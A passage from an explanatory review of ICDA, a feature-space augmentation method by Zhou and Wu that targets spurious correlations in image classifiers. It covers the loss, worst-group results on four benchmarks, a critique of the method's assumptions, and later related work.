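where *μ*(*c*) is the average of the features in class *c*. The label stays the same. If most ducks in the training set are on water and most dogs are on grass, a dog in water may have features close to those of a duck. ICDA moves them further towards "duck" and keeps the label "dog", so that the network learns not to treat water as a sign of a duck.

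The factor *α*(*c*) is meant to measure how strongly the example is spuriously correlated with class *c*. Zhou and Wu set it to the cosine of the angle between the example's features and the last layer's weights for class *c*. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the cosine is negative, *α*(*c*) is set to 0 and the program makes no copies towards that class.

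The number of copies also depends on the share *π*(*y*) of training examples that belong to the example's own class:

copies = *M* × *α*(*c*)/*π*(*y*)

where *M* is the same for all examples. If the cosine is 0.4 and dogs make up 10% of the training set, the relative strength is 0.4/0.1 = 4. If dogs make up half of it, the strength is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. With *M* = 10, that means 40 copies in the first case and 8 in the second. Examples from rare classes and examples that resemble another class therefore get the most copies.

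### The ICDA loss

Letting *M* grow to infinity again replaces the copies with a formula. If *s*(*c*) is the score for class *c*, the final loss for one example is

log(1 + sum over *c* ≠ *y* of exp[*s*(*c*) − *s*(*y*) + *φ*(*c*)])

with

*φ*(*c*) = (*λ*/2) × Δ(*c*)ᵀ*V*′Δ(*c*) + *λ* × *α*′(*c*) × Δ(*c*)·*μ*(*c*) + log[*π*(*c*)/*π*(*y*)] + *βa*

Here *α*′(*c*) is *α*(*c*) divided by the number of other classes. *V*′ is the covariance of the example's own class plus the other classes' covariances, each multiplied by its *α*′. The last term uses *a* = (1 − cosine with the example's own class)/2, and *β* is 0.1. The larger *φ*(*c*) is, the larger the lead the correct class needs over class *c* to reach the same loss.

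| Term | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Covariance | A larger lead where the features of the relevant classes vary |
| Class average | A boundary closer to the average of class *c*, which leaves more room for class *y* |
| Class shares | A larger lead for examples from rare classes |
| Own-class angle | A larger lead for examples that fit their own class poorly |

The terms can differ greatly in size. If dogs are 10% of the data and wolves are 50%, the class shares add log 5, or 1.61, to the wolf score for every picture of a dog. For a dog whose cosine with its own class is 0.2, the last term adds only 0.04.

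The final loss also differs somewhat from the one that infinitely many copies would give. In that loss, the strengths of 4 and 0.8 would be weights. Zhou and Wu replaced these weights with required leads because weighting has little effect once a network fits every training example. They also dropped part of the class-average term and used two approximations. The derivation therefore only partly justifies the final loss, and it is probably best to judge the loss by its results.

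### Worst-group accuracy on four datasets

Zhou and Wu tested ICDA on four datasets with known spurious correlations: CelebA, Waterbirds, CivilComments and coloured MNIST. Their version of coloured MNIST has two classes, low and high digits, and 80% of the digits in each class have that class's usual colour.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced with Waterbirds, concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss, so it needs group labels. LISA trains on blends of selected pairs of examples.

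| Method | CelebA | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimisation | 77.8% | 70.3% | 75.6% | 66.3% |
| Upweighting | 83.3% | 66.0% | 88.0% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | 87.2% | 68.6% | 90.6% | 70.0% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 73.3% | 89.2% | 72.6% |
| ICDA | 90.7% | 75.3% | 90.7% | 73.5% |

ICDA beat GroupDRO by 3.5 points or more on three datasets and tied with it on Waterbirds. On those three, LISA was a stronger competitor than GroupDRO, and ICDA beat it by 0.9 to 2.0 points. Results for the same method vary between papers. For GroupDRO on Waterbirds, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists 86.5%, while *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists 91.4%. Differences of a point or two are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

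ICDA's worst-group accuracy on coloured MNIST is probably close to the highest that can be expected, because the dataset's designers gave a random quarter of the digits the wrong label. If this applies to the test set too, a classifier that used only shape would get 75% right in every group, and no classifier could be expected to do better than that on its worst group.

The comparison includes no hand-crafted edits and no causal generative models, the two approaches that ICDA is meant to replace. It also leaves out implicit semantic data augmentation, so it doesn't measure what shifting towards other classes adds. The only comparison with image generators uses ordinary, non-causal ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with no deliberately added spurious correlation. ICDA's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 4.89%, compared with 5.98% for implicit semantic data augmentation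 and 6.32% for the best generator.

The efficiency claim has better support. ICDA lengthened training by 5% to 7%, whereas adding one edited copy of every image doubles the number of images in each pass through the data. The claim that accuracy doesn't require explicit samples remains largely untested. Roder and Schweighofer's pasted backgrounds gave a higher score on Waterbirds (92.2%), but the set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough.

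### Closeness to another class

ICDA's main weakness is that an example may resemble another class because of features the network needs. A husky's features may point towards "wolf" because the photograph shows snow, a non-causal attribute the network should learn to ignore, or because huskies are shaped like wolves, and the network needs information about shape. The cosine could be 0.4 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

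*Semantics-Aware Generative Latent Data Augmentation for Learning in Low-Resource Domains* (2026) also creates artificial features, but it treats this kind of closeness as useful knowledge, assuming that similar classes have something real in common. When a class has few examples, the generator draws on the most closely related classes.

The direction of the shift raises the same problem. Suppose a network that classifies the cows and camels has two features, shape (1 for a cow and −1 for a camel) and background (1 for grass and −1 for sand). If 90% of the camels are on sand, the average camel has a shape of −1 and a background of −0.8. When *α* is 0.4, the average shift towards "camel" changes a cow's shape by −0.4 and its background by −0.32.

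A background edit would not have changed the shape. Zhou and Wu have the same goal, and in their causal graph augmentation changes the non-causal features and preserves the causal ones. But a class average contains both kinds of feature, and in this example the shift changes the causal feature more than the non-causal one. The class-average term in the loss also penalises the network's reliance on shape slightly more than its reliance on the background.

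One reply is that a small shift leaves the label correct. The cow's shape value falls from 1 to 0.6, which is still closer to a cow than to a camel. The shift may also matter less than which examples ICDA emphasizes. If a network relies on the background, cows on sand will be closer to "camel" than cows on grass are, so ICDA gives the cows on sand a larger *α*. These examples contradict the shortcut, so giving them more influence should help even if the shift is imprecise.

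*ProME* (2026) supports this reading. It compares how close an example is to typical members of its own class and of other classes, and argues that this helps to find, without group labels, examples that conflict with a shortcut. Its experiments use versions of the same four datasets as ICDA's, all of which have strong, known shortcuts. Closeness to the wrong class is therefore more likely to be spurious there than in a dataset of similar dog breeds.

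### Ablations and tests with balanced classes

Zhou and Wu tested three parts of the loss by removing them one at a time: the information about other classes, the class shares and the own-class angle. On versions of CIFAR with unequal class sizes, each removal made the results worse. On ordinary CIFAR, where the class shares cancel out, removing either of the other two parts also made them worse. They did not repeat these tests on the four datasets with known shortcuts.

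This leaves open how much of the gain there comes from balancing the classes. Only 15% of the CelebA training portraits show blond hair, so the class shares add 1.74 to the non-blond score of each blond portrait. This helps blond men, who have only 1,387 training images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that several ways of balancing the classes gave nearly the same average accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds, and concluded that balancing mainly affects the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy could therefore rise even if the shifts towards other classes had no effect.

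Two other benchmarks, ImageNet-GLT and MSCOCO-GLT, each include a test in which the mix of attributes changes between training and testing but the class shares do not. Class balance therefore cannot explain the results on these tests. Logit adjustment, which uses only the class shares, scored exactly the same as ordinary training on both. RISDA, like ICDA, uses the averages and covariances of related classes, but it treats all examples of a class alike.

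| Method | ImageNet-GLT | MSCOCO-GLT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.7% | 50.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 41.7% | 50.2% |
| Implicit semantic augmentation | 47.6% | 54.4% |
| RISDA | 47.3% | 54.6% |
| ICDA | 50.5% | 56.5% |

ICDA improved on both earlier feature-based methods by 2 to 3 points, which is the best evidence that adjusting the augmentation for each example is useful. However, most of the total improvement came from implicit semantic augmentation, which does not use information about other classes.

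The formula also makes the explanation for the extra gain doubtful. It divides *α*(*c*) by the number of other classes, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a cosine of 0.4 becomes about 0.0004, and the term that moves an example towards one particular class almost disappears. The gain on ImageNet-GLT probably comes from the covariances and the own-class angle instead.

### Images reconstructed from shifted features

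Features are hard to inspect, unlike edited images, so Zhou and Wu converted some of the shifted features back into pictures. The published examples show dogs on grass, in water and on a sofa, and animals from new viewpoints. The settings are more varied than those the two earlier feature-based methods produced. These pictures suggest that the shifts can change the background and leave the animal recognisable, contrary to what the two-feature example would predict.

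They also made heat maps of the regions that influenced each prediction. For a picture of a Brittany spaniel, the network trained with implicit semantic augmentation relied on the water and predicted "drake", while the one trained with ICDA relied on the dog and classified it correctly. In other pictures, the ICDA network relied on the animal but still misclassified it.

These are selected examples, and Zhou and Wu do not report how often a shift also changed the animal. Converting the features back into pictures may also hide such changes, because a generator trained on real photographs could turn a slightly wolf-like dog into an ordinary one. A stronger test would be to have people label a large random sample of the reconstructed pictures.

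The teacher in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* provides this kind of check, but ICDA keeps the old label without checking. Adding a similar check to ICDA would require generating images, which it was designed to avoid.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

The lead researcher on ICDA later returned to hand-crafted edits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a small second network to set how much is added to each class score. Its inputs are ten measurements of how the classifier handles an example, such as the loss and how far the correct class's score is ahead of the others. The second network learns from a small set of reference images in which a program has replaced either the object or the background, as in Chang and colleagues' work.

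For Waterbirds, the reference set was ten images from each of the four groups. With the edits, worst-group accuracy rose from 90.1% to 91.8% and average accuracy from 91.3% to 93.3%. The knowledge that backgrounds don't matter therefore made a difference with only a few dozen images. Some of the gain may come from having more reference images, since the edits tripled their number. Choosing ten images from each group also requires group labels.

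The edits were less clearly useful against unequal class sizes. A version of ICDA that also learns from reference images, but does not edit them, had slightly lower error rates than the 2025 method in all four CIFAR tests. Zhou and colleagues do not compare their method with ICDA in their tables, but they include one method that trains on explicit counterfactual images, Augmentation by Counterfactual Explanation. It reached only 75.1% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, but it was designed to correct overconfident classifiers, so this is not a strong test of explicit edits.

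*ConStyX* (2025) shifts internal features along the directions in which each class varies to help medical image segmentation work on scans from new sources. It uses gradients to decide how far to shift them, but takes the directions only from the example's own class. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) adds a penalty on internal features instead of creating new ones.

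ICDA reached 90.7% on both Waterbirds and CelebA, but methods that use group labels have overtaken it on Waterbirds. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, according to the comparison in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* lists 93.5% and 92.0% for CPT, a method from 2024. ICDA's results are still good given that its loss uses only class labels.

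Methods that generate explicit images have also improved. *SAGE* (2026) generates training images from prompts and uses no group labels for training or model selection. It exceeded the worst-group accuracy of the best competing method without group labels by 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 7.7 on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift, a set of natural photographs.
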